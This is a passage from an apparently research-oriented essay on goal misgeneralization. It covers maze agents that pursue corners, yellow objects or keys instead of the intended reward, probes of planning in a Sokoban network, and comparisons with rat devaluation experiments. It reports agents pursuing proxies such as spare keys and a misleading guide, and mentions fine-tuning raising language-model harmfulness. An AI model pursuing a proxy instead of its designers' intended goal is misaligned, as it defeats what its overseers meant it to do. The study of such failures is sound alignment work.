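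The network's activations nevertheless encode the presence of cheese at any distance. The author trained simple classifiers to detect from the activations whether the maze contained cheese, and they were perfect in most layers. By the third block the author tested, a single activation was enough. Missing information therefore does not explain the cases where the mouse ignores distant cheese.

In a maze without walls, the mouse wanders in the middle. If it steered for the corner, an empty maze should be the easiest of all. The wandering suggests that its attraction to the corner depends partly on the walls, as it would if it had learned which passages to follow rather than which place to reach. However, a maze without walls is very different from anything the network was trained on, and the author warns against drawing general conclusions from it.

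### The detour test

Shard theorists have proposed a behavioural test for agents like this one. They would put the agent in a new level with several things that went along with reward in training, placed so that reaching one requires a detour on the way to another. If the agent makes the detour, it must value the thing it detours for to some degree. If it never detours for something, however short the detour, it doesn't value that thing. Varying the distances shows how much the agent values each one.

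Turner and colleagues describe two mazes that amount to such a test. In one, the mouse goes four squares out of its way to take the cheese. In the other, the cheese is only two squares off the route to the corner but farther from the top right, and the mouse passes it by. If cheese had a fixed value for this mouse, the mouse would make the shorter detour too. Its behavior fits a goal such as "cheese, preferably near the top right", but also a response to cheese that is strongest in the region where it earned rewards.

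The test has weaknesses in this game. Taking the cheese ends the level, so a mouse that goes for it gives up the corner altogether rather than making a true detour. It is also hard to define what the mouse loses by a detour, because a few extra steps barely change the return. A simple habit of approaching any cheese within four squares would also produce detours.

An agent may also take a detour because a region resembles its goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied agents that receive the goal as part of their input. These agents went to the nearest region whose internal representation was similar to the goal's, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal. Agents that eventually reached the goal often made this detour too. An observer applying the detour test would conclude that the agents valued these regions, although they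 went there because of the similarity to the goal.

The most informative result for the maze network comes from an experiment in which Mini and colleagues lengthened the path to the cheese without moving the cheese farther away. The mouse changed its behaviour, which it would not have done if it responded only to nearby cheese, so the network takes into account the route as well as the cheese's position. Together with the redirection experiments, this favours the goal reading, in which some part of the network receives a location and produces moves that lead there.

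The skill reading better explains which location has the most influence. The mouse sometimes ignores cheese that it has detected, depending on how far away the cheese is and how close it is to the usual corner. These are the conditions under which approaching cheese was rewarded in training, and they have little to do with how easily the mouse could reach the cheese now. The network therefore looks like a general skill at reaching places combined with learned conditions for choosing between them. It is reasonable to call this "several goals" if that doesn't imply that the mouse compares the cheese with the corner and picks the better one.

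### A network that plans

None of these experiments shows whether the maze network works out its route in advance. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates this question in a different agent, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player must push four boxes onto four marked targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level impossible to finish.

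The agent's recurrent network carries activations from one step to the next, which gives it a memory, and runs its layers three times before each move. The designers did not build in a model of the game or a search procedure. Bush and colleagues count such an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its moves accordingly.

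The researchers looked for two pieces of information about each square of the grid: from which direction the player will next step onto it, and in which direction the player will next push a box off it. The possible answers to both are up, down, left, right and never. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of activations for each answer. Each probe received only the 32 activations that a layer holds for one square. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the game's picture instead, so the network must have computed most of the prediction of its future moves.

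The predictions for all the squares together form a map of the intended route. Bush and colleagues watched paths on this map grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When a path turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. If the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps of a level, the predictions became more accurate over those steps. They also show examples in which walls appear or disappear during a level and the plan changes in response. This is the blocked-route test from the first section, except that researchers can see the new route before the agent takes it.

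To check that the agent follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. They then added probe weights to the activations for individual squares, using the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route.

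| What had a short and a long route | Success with trained probes, by layer | Success with random probes, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| The player, on its way to the boxes | 94.6%, 90.1%, 98.8% | 33.7%, 29.8%, 27.8% |
| A box, on its way to a target | 56.2%, 72.7%, 80.6% | 31.5%, 30.9%, 4.1% |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often in some cases, and their results varied a lot from probe to probe, but the trained probes did much better in every layer. In the examples the researchers show, the rest of the map also changed to fit the new route, so the edits did more than force a single move.

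Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the mechanism in another network of the same design. They found that individual channels hold the plan directly, with separate channels for each direction of movement. Filters extend a path by one square at a time, and negative values at obstacles spread back along a bad path and erase it. When the researchers deleted what 59 of these channels had stored from the previous step, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced the number of levels solved by only 10.5%.

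Those 37 include several channels that mark the targets' locations, much like the cheese-tracking channels in the maze network. The small loss does not mean that the targets are unimportant, because every picture shows them again and the network can recompute their locations at once, whereas it needs several steps to rebuild a long plan.

A plan shows that an agent chooses moves for what they lead to, which is strong evidence against the replay or the reflex. It does not show that the agent's target is the intended one, because an agent can plan just as carefully for a proxy. When Bush and colleagues edited their agent's plan, it took another route but still pushed the boxes onto the same targets. Mini and colleagues edited channel 55, and the mouse used the same route-finding ability to go somewhere else. A network could also steer for a place without a plan if it worked out a good next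 move from scratch at every step.

In the Sokoban experiments, the targets in the picture were also the ones that earned the reward, so the intended target was never separated from any proxy for it. Finding out what this agent plans for would require training it on levels where the targets always lie next to some other feature, such as a particular kind of wall, and then moving the targets away from that feature.

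## Yellow gem or red line: how the random seed can settle the target

After the coin and cheese experiments, which separated an object from its usual place, another experiment by Langosco and colleagues separated two features of the object itself. They replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line, put it on a random square of each training maze and rewarded the agent for reaching it. They then tested the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but usually went to the gem. Over 102 runs, it chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

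### Why neither choice is wrong

Every training maze contained one object, a yellow line. An agent that went for yellow things, for lines or for any object would have earned the same reward on every level. All the training levels were therefore non-distinguishing, in the sense used for the corner task.

In the corner task, the cheese was still in the test maze, so walking to the empty corner was a failure under the training reward. Here neither object is a yellow line, so the training reward, taken literally, is zero for both. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines rather than gems. If the designer wanted it to collect yellow things, the agent did as intended.

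Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested whether the agent had learned to pursue a colour, the obvious explanation of its behaviour. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained more than 1,000 agents and ran them through more than 10 million test episodes. They found that an agent's choice between the yellow gem and the red line can depend on its random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on.

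### Lines that disappear

They began with the original code and noticed that the game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, this leaves a square only two or three pixels wide, and a thin line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original result relatively weak for this reason, but a rough calculation suggests that it still holds. If the two objects vanish independently, the agent can see only the gem in 40% of levels (0.8 × 0.5) and only the line in 10%. In the other 50% it sees both or neither. An agent with no preference would go to whichever object it saw and otherwise choose evenly, so it would reach the gem first in about 65% of levels. The reported 89% is well above that and close to the 90% expected from an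 agent that always goes to a visible gem and otherwise reaches either object by chance.

The missing lines may also have affected what the agent learned. In training, it often had to find a line it couldn't see, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a fallback such as following the left wall.

### A hundred agents in a smaller maze

To remove these complications, they used only 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends, so the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours and ended each test episode when the mouse reached either one. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as the 2022 agent had.

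They then trained 100 agents, changing only the seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured competence by the average number of steps the mouse took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference by how often the mouse reached a given object first.

Even a mouse that always heads for the gem will not always reach it first, because it sometimes steps on the line on the way. To measure this, the researchers tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of episodes, so they count reaching the gem first in 80% of episodes as a full preference for the gem. By the same reasoning, 20% is a full preference for the line and 50% is no preference. If a mouse sets out for the gem in a share p of episodes, it should reach the gem first in about 0.8p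 + 0.2(1 − p) of them. A score of 74% would mean that it set out for the gem 90% of the time.

Given a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and took short routes to it. Several showed no preference but were just as competent. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent. Some agents therefore preferred colour to shape when the line was red, but shape to colour when it was green. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their competence.

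### Finding yellow without seeing yellow

The explanation lies in how the picture reaches the network. It comes as three grids of numbers, or channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue light at each point on a scale from 0 to 255. There is no yellow channel. Pure yellow is full red plus full green:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
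| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a black background, a network can find the yellow line equally well through the red channel or the green one. Suppose an agent relies on the green channel. A red line has a value of 0 there, just like the background, so when the agent chooses between a red line and a yellow gem, it detects only the gem and goes to it. When the line is green, the agent detects both objects and can go to the line, whose shape earned rewards in training.

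For an agent that relies on the red channel, the results are reversed. It detects both the red line and the gem, so it can choose the line. It can't detect a green line, so it goes to the gem.

| Choice | Agent relying on the green channel | Agent relying on the red channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem, goes to it | Sees both, can choose the line |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees both, can choose the line | Sees only the gem, goes to it |
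| Red line or green line | Goes to the green line | Goes to the red line |

Someone who tested only with a red line would conclude that the first agent pursues yellow things and the second pursues lines, while someone who tested only with a green line would conclude the opposite about each. The explanation requires the agents to respond somewhat to shape, because an agent that went to anything bright in its channel would split its choices evenly whenever both objects showed up.

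The mazes in the first batch had textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why red and green lines gave such different results. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the two colours were much more alike. Given a choice between a red and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels.

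The table also implies that an agent that prefers the green line to the red line should prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In a regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75). The relationship is fairly strong, but the researchers had expected it to be more robust.

### What the channels do not explain

One of the exceptions is Agent-8894, named after its seed. It prefers the green line to the red line, which suggests that it relies on the green channel, but it also prefers the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel would not see the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent learned to favor the line's shape and, less strongly, the color green.

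The blue line is harder to explain. On a black background it doesn't appear in the red or green channel, so an agent that relied on either should ignore the line and walk to the gem. Some agents instead lost their competence, so blue light must have affected them even though the training object contained none. Another batch of 100 agents, trained to reach a red line, provides a clue. When the alternative was a blue or green line, some of these agents reached the red line first in more than 80% of episodes. This is more often than a full preference for red should produce, so they seem to have steered around the other line. The researchers suggest that these agents may perceive lines in unfamiliar colours as walls.

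Given a yellow line and a red gem, agents from that batch divided about evenly between them. This surprised Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who could not explain the split. They had expected the agents to have only one way to detect a red line on black, because it appears in only one channel. Both the yellow line and the red gem are fully bright in the red channel, so something else must decide the choice. Some agents may follow the shape while others avoid the green light in the yellow line.

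### One agent in 512

To look for rarer behaviour, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. White is fully bright in all three channels, which leaves even more ways to detect the line. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and found several that behaved unlike almost all the others:

- Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.
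- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly favoured purple lines.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly competent in every test.
- Agent-9510 lost much of its competence when the maze contained two white lines.

With 1,000 levels per test, chance moves a preference score by only one or two percentage points, so a strong preference like Agent-439's is a real property of that network, even though a search through 512 agents and 11 tests will always find some oddities. How often such a preference arises is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the rate is 1 in 512, a researcher who trains ten agents has a 98% chance of missing the behaviour.

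Reliance on the blue channel, where a white gem shows up and a yellow line does not, probably does not fully explain Agent-439's behavior either. Agent-410 had a very high preference for blue lines but lacked Agent-439's combination of skill and preference for the white gem.

### A crude detector can still supply a target

"It wants yellow things" was a fair summary of what the 2022 agent did, but it described how a detector responded to two particular objects. Retraining with another seed can change the detector, and so the apparent target, without making the agent any worse at getting through mazes. Langosco and colleagues had found their results consistent across several seeds. Most of the 100 agents in the smaller maze also agreed when the line was red, and how much they differed became clear only when it was green. Agreement between seeds on one test is therefore weak evidence that the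 networks have the same target.

One can reply that a goal-directed agent can have a crude way of recognising its target. Someone with red-green colour blindness who picks an unripe strawberry was still looking for a ripe one. An agent that detects its target through the green channel may likewise steer towards whatever it detects. The trained agents reached objects on random squares of unfamiliar mazes in about 4 steps, so they must have used the objects' locations to choose their moves. On this view, the seed affects which goal the agent has, or how it recognises the goal, but not whether it has one.

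Unlike these agents, the strawberry picker can taste the berry and notice the mistake, which shows what the picker was after. The agents have no second way to check, so their behaviour is the same whether they mistake the gem for a yellow line or pursue whatever is bright in green. This is an instance of the general problem of how finely to describe a goal.

The experiments also don't rule out the skill reading. In a maze this small, a network might succeed by using learned responses to familiar layouts, and the researchers did not block any routes to test this. When both objects were invisible, some agents needed only 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. They had apparently learned a way of searching that works without a visible target.

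Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything meaningful about colour or shape. They expect more complex agents that work from images to have a real preference between the two, and they note that objects in real images rarely have colours as pure as those in the maze.

Brown and Young did find such a preference, but in the opposite direction. In their slightly larger mazes with more shapes, shape usually influenced an agent's choice between new objects more than colour did. To predict preferences from an agent's training, they gave each colour and shape a salience, which represents how readily the network learns to value it. In the simplest version of their model, an agent that has trained on one object values another object according to the features they share, each weighted by the square of its salience. Suppose shape has a salience of 2 and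 colour a salience of 1, and the agent trained on a red cross. A blue cross then has 4/5 of the red cross's value (2² out of 2² + 1²), and a red ring has 1/5.

Their model uses the same saliences for every agent, and they trained each agent with only one seed. The line-and-gem results suggest that saliences can differ from seed to seed, at least when two features are equally easy to learn from.

### Seeds in language models

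Small language models can also learn different rules depending on the seed when their training data fit two rules. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds for each setting. The English rule moves the main auxiliary verb, so "The dog that can bark will run" becomes "Will the dog that can bark run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that bark will run?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, although most of the other sentences had a structure that favoured the English one.

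On new sentences that distinguished the rules, most six-layer models always followed the English rule, and some always followed the simpler one. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. In this experiment, greater capacity made each model more consistent but did not lead all the models to the same rule.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found similar divisions among 270 small networks that judged strings of brackets. In training, a network could be right either by checking that the brackets nested properly or by checking that there were equal numbers of each kind. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy. On strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but the wrong order, they split into groups that followed different rules. The number of layers and the penalty on large weights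 had the most influence on the split, but the seed also affected it.

A few networks judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have been using that rule on the training strings, because it misjudges half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, a network's behavior under new conditions may come from something that played no part in its success in training. The researchers could often predict which rule a network would follow on new strings by examining its attention patterns on familiar ones.

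These are differences in rules, and the networks had no target to navigate to. The evidence for larger models is more mixed. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and retrained it with 80 seeds. When a tenth of the data came from a multiple-choice test, some runs learned to answer in the required format and others did not. A model three times the size learned the format with every seed, so the seed affected this skill only in the smaller model.

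Seeds also affect how much a model changes in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning gave a one-billion-weight Llama model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Randomness in the model's answers may explain part of the gap. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful with every seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found a smaller effect, with scores for agreement with Democratic Party positions typically varying by 0.012 to 0.076 across three seeds, though the training had covered the questions used.

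Larger models may depend less on their seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' word predictions became more alike again across seeds late in training, while smaller models' never did. However, models with similar predictions on average may still behave differently in rare situations, which is where the maze agents differed.

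None of this work shows a large model whose target changes with the seed while its skill stays the same, and few studies could have detected one. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of seeds across fifty training runs, but its largest models had only 410 million weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared harmful behaviour across 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning data with one seed each, because more seeds would have taken far more computing time. Some of the differences it found between models may therefore be due to the seeds.

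## Keys, shields and guides: pursuing what used to help

In the experiments so far, the proxy only accompanied the reward. Walking to the corner never made the cheese appear there. But an agent may also learn to pursue something it needs to earn its reward, such as a key, a shield or a reliable guide. If the agent still pursues that thing after it stops being useful, we can ask whether the agent ever pursued it as a means to the reward.

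### More keys than chests

Matthew Barnett proposed a game of this kind in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting Heist, another Procgen maze game. As in the later gridworld version, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The agent picks up any key it walks over, and the keys it holds appear in the top-right corner of the picture.

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so there was always a chest for each key to open. Collecting keys alone earned no reward, so the network also had to learn to open chests, but nothing in training taught it when to stop collecting keys.

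At test the researchers reversed the ratio, so that there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the key icons in its own inventory display. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that key collection was easier to learn because it happens more often than the reward. The same bias appeared in the gridworld version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* was also drawn to a useless key.

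Collecting spare keys is a better detour test than the maze, where taking the cheese ended the level. Here the agent can pick up a spare key and still open the chest afterwards, so the trip is a detour. These detours show that keys attract the agent even when they are useless, but not whether the agent has keys as a goal or has learned to approach any key it sees.

The inventory icons favour the second description. They show keys the agent already holds, so an agent trying to get more keys would gain nothing by reaching them, but one that approaches whatever looks like a key would still go for them. Chests were plentiful in training, so the agent probably seldom held many keys at once and had little chance to learn that a row of icons is not worth approaching.

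### What the spare keys cost

Langosco and colleagues point out that collecting the extra keys lowers the agent's discounted return. But the loss is quite small with their discount factor of 0.999. Suppose an invented level has six keys and three chests, with each chest worth 1 point. An efficient agent fetches one key for each chest and opens the chests on moves 20, 40 and 60. A collector opens the first two at the same times, then spends 60 moves gathering the three spare keys before it opens the last. A distracted agent opens two chests and chases the icons until time runs out.

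| Agent | Chests opened on moves | Discounted return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 20, 40, 60 | 0.999¹⁹ + 0.999³⁹ + 0.999⁵⁹ ≈ 2.886 | – |
| Collector | 20, 40, 120 | 0.999¹⁹ + 0.999³⁹ + 0.999¹¹⁹ ≈ 2.831 | 1.9% |
| Distracted | 20, 40 | 0.999¹⁹ + 0.999³⁹ ≈ 1.943 | 32.7% |

The detour for the spare keys reduces the collector's return by less than 2%. Even if an agent opens a chest 500 moves late, the chest keeps about 61% of its value. Langosco and colleagues found that the average return was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. Delay alone is unlikely to explain a large drop, so the agent probably left many chests unopened. However, if the test levels had fewer chests that an agent could open, part of the drop has nothing to do with the agent's target.

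For the same reason, a few training levels with spare keys would have done little to correct an agent that collected every key and then opened every chest. Those levels would have penalised an agent much more for leaving chests unopened.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

In the experiment with keys, the researchers changed the levels, but Shah and colleagues built a game in which the agent itself causes the change. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 point for each apple. The monsters chase the agent, and each turn they have a 20% chance of moving twice. If the agent has no shield, it loses 1 point when it runs into a monster. If it has one, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent can hold up to ten shields.

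Shields give no reward but are very useful early on. In a sample episode, the agent lost four points to monsters in three steps. It then picked up a shield and used it to destroy a monster on the next step. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on episodes of 200 steps. They used ten random seeds for each length, dropped the best and worst, and ran each remaining agent through 100 episodes. Agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but trained agents have often destroyed them all after that. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields even then. Agents trained on 100 steps had experienced the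 period after the monsters were destroyed, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

The agents trained on short episodes did not ignore apples, even late in the test. Shah and colleagues place these agents' behaviour in the middle of a range from always preferring shields to preferring them only when there are monsters. Every policy in that range does well in a 25-step episode. Similarly, the maze agents' attraction to the cheese and to the corner seemed to vary by degrees.

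The agent receives the whole grid and the number of shields it holds, so its input showed that no monsters were left. But it may have had no way to learn that they would not come back. An agent that cared only about apples and safety, and expected more monsters, would also have reason to stock up on shields. Such an agent would have the intended goal but a wrong forecast. Testing the agent when it already holds ten shields would help, because another shield cannot protect it further. If it still goes out of its way for one, stocking up is a poor explanation.

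### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues' other example is MEDAL-ADR, an agent that an earlier project had trained to learn by watching others. They did not design it to fail. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that is random in each episode. It does not know the order at the start. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for a wrong one.

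Five spheres can be visited in 120 orders, so finding the right one by trial and error is inefficient. Training sometimes included a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared partway through the episode. Following earned no reward in itself, but the network was also trained to predict the partner's position relative to the agent, which pushed it to keep track of the partner.

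For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that was present throughout and always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere and kept losing points. Across 100 random seeds, the agent did far worse than a policy that moves at random, and worse than if it had stood still.

The agent receives its past reward as part of each observation, so in principle it could have detected the losses, left the partner and explored. Shah and colleagues write that it would ideally do so after the first wrong sphere. This makes the failure more striking than the coin or cheese cases, in which the agent received no signal that it had gone wrong.

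But a network will change its behavior in response to a negative number in its input only if it has learned to use that number. An agent that followed a reliable partner in training would rarely have lost points by doing so, so training gave it little practice at abandoning a partner. The original developers suggested training with a wider range of partners, so that the agent learns whom to follow.

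Following a partner around obstacles in an unfamiliar world is also more flexible than running right in CoinRun, because the agent has to adjust its route as the partner moves. When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When the agent followed the anti-expert, its skills stayed intact, and "keep up with the partner" describes what it did well. That could be a goal, or it could be a tracking skill that training never connected to whether the partner was right.

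### Testing competence by retraining

For all three agents, the diagnosis of goal misgeneralization depends on the agent being competent at the intended task. Shah and colleagues propose a criterion for this. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with how long the task would take to learn from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a language model's prompt or training a network further on a small amount of data. Goal misgeneralization then requires that the model

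- is capable of the intended task in the new setting,
- does not behave in a way that fits that task, and
- behaves in a way that fits some other task.

Their simplest illustration is a program that books flights. It gives each flight a score by multiplying the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night by three weights and adding up the results. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the program has learned 1, −5 and 2. In one training choice, both sets of weights favour the same flight:

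| Flight | Score with the customer's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 7, non-stop, at night | −10 | 9 |
| Costs 4, one stop, at night | −12 | 1 |
| Costs 8, one stop, by day | −13 | 3 |

Given other choices, the program picks expensive night flights, which the customer hates. It can still book the right ones, because changing two numbers would make it do so. No setting of its weights would let it book by a feature it does not calculate.

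Shah and colleagues' criterion can distinguish between agents that behave the same way. In the small maze from the first section, the corner-walker and the replay both go to the empty corner when the cheese moves. The corner-walker already finds paths, so a little retraining might be enough to change its destination. The replay has only a list of moves and would have to learn a new list for every position of the cheese, so the criterion would count its failure as one of capability. Langosco and colleagues' definition has no retraining requirement.

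Watching the key and shield agents settles much of the question of whether they lack skill or pursue the wrong goal. The key agent opens some chests before collecting spare keys, and the shield agent eats apples between shields. Both show the relevant ability in the same episode in which they neglect the intended target. The agent with the bad guide is a harder case. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as getting around the environment and imitating another agent, but to do well with an anti-expert it would need to work out the order from its own gains and losses. If it could not quickly learn to do that, its failure would be partly one of capability, even though it follows its partner skilfully.

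Shah and colleagues did not retrain the agent to settle this, and they did not fine-tune the shield agents that had trained on 25 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps learned the right behaviour from scratch, which shows that the network can learn it but doesn't show how fast the 25-step agents could be corrected. Shah and colleagues call the criterion provisional, and it has no threshold for "quickly". A network with good vision and movement will learn almost any new task in its world faster than an untrained one, so under a loose threshold it would count as having abilities it never had.

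### Spoiling the reward

The question of whether an agent does something for its result is an old one in animal psychology, and there is a standard test for it, outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran it on hungry rats in four stages:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind that did not depend on pressing.
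2. The experimenters gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had earned and the other half an aversion to the free food.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but no food came.
4. The lever produced food again, which allowed the experimenters to check that the two aversions were equally strong.

To create the aversion, experimenters let a rat eat the food and then inject the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, a later paper, gives typical amounts and timings. On three consecutive days the rats received 40 free portions, followed immediately by the injection. The ten-minute test without food took place 24 hours later, and the fifteen-minute test with food took place the day after that.

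The third stage is decisive because the lever delivers no food. If it still delivered the spoiled food, a rat might stop pressing just because each press now had an unpleasant result. Without food, the rat can press less only if it connects the lever with that particular food and takes into account that the food has become unpleasant. A rat that has only learned to press when it sees the lever should continue as before.

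Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less when they had developed an aversion to the food they had earned. Because the other rats had also been ill, a general loss of appetite does not explain the difference. More recent experiments often make the comparison within each animal. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, each rat worked for both food pellets and a sugar solution, and the experimenters devalued only one of the two rewards.

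The review *Predictive representations* (2024) draws on these experiments and on a further study by Adams (1982). Rats tend to press less for a spoiled food after moderate training, but to keep pressing after extensive training. Psychologists call the first behavior goal-directed action and the second habit. Dickinson argued that habits form because a well-trained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences how pressing more or less changes what it gets, not because of the amount of training itself. Rewards that depend only loosely on the rate of pressing can produce a habit even after little training. The same movement can therefore be a goal-directed action in one rat and a habit in another. Habits are harder to produce in people, and *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) notes five failed attempts.

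### A rat's version of keys and chests

One devaluation experiment closely resembles the key game. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The second action delivered a drink only if the rat had done the first. The rats practised with water and then had one session with sugar solution. Half were injected immediately afterwards with a substance that made them ill. The others received the same injection six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar.

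In the next day's test, without a drink, the rats that had been ill immediately did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. Like the key agent, they kept doing the preparatory step even though what it prepared for had lost its value.

In another experiment, the researchers let some of the rats taste the sugar again after the illness, away from the chain and the lever. Those rats did less of the first action in the test, so persisting with it was not simply a habit. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the value of an early step depends on what the rat has learned by tasting the outcome, while actions close to the reward respond to a more direct process. Persistence at an early step may therefore mean the animal has not yet found out what the outcome is now worth.

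### Rats and frozen networks

The comparison holds in one important respect. In both cases an agent learns a behaviour that leads to reward, the conditions change, and the experimenter observes whether the behaviour continues before new learning can correct it. Withholding the food prevents most of this learning in rats, and freezing the weights before the test prevents all of it in the three networks.

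Chests, apples and correctly visited spheres were worth as much in the tests as in training, but the tests changed whether keys, shields and the partner still led to them. An agent could respond to such a change but not to a devalued reward, and the reverse is also possible.

The cheese-walker from the first section, which fits the goal reading very well, shows why the devaluation and blocked-route tests should not be confused. Suppose the designers announce that cheese will earn nothing from now on. If the weights are frozen and no part of the input represents the cheese's value, the mouse will still walk to the cheese, which would be a habit by the rat test. Devaluation tests whether behaviour depends on an outcome's current value, while the blocked route tests whether behaviour steers towards the outcome at all, so a network can pass the blocked-route test and fail the devaluation test.

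Freezing an agent's weights also removes a chance to correct itself that rats have. In *Stimulus control of habits*, habitual rats pressed a lever as much as before for a spoiled food while none arrived, but less than the other rats once the lever delivered it. The agent with the bad guide kept following it although it lost points for each wrong sphere. That doesn't necessarily make it more rigid than a habitual rat, because the rats could learn during the test. The agent could adjust only in ways that its fixed weights already allowed, such as by remembering what had happened earlier in the episode.

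A fairer comparison is an agent that never stops learning, and Shah and colleagues trained one. It earns a point for each tree it chops on a grid that holds up to ten. With n trees standing, the chance that another appears at each step is

r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

The chance of a new tree growing is about 29% with nine trees, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent chopped badly, so any improvement in chopping raised its reward. Then it became good enough to fell all the trees in most of its environments, and for a long time it got almost no reward. It too had kept doing what used to help, until further training taught it to leave trees alone when there were six or fewer and to chop when there were seven or more. When the researchers set the minimum chance to zero, the agent still wiped out the trees and could not recover.

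Schulz and Scheuber describe two ways to run a true devaluation test on a trained network. Researchers can set the reward to zero in a separate phase, or tell the agent about the change if it understands language, and then test it without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber also point out that one advantage over testing animals is that researchers can copy a trained machine exactly and use the copy as the control.

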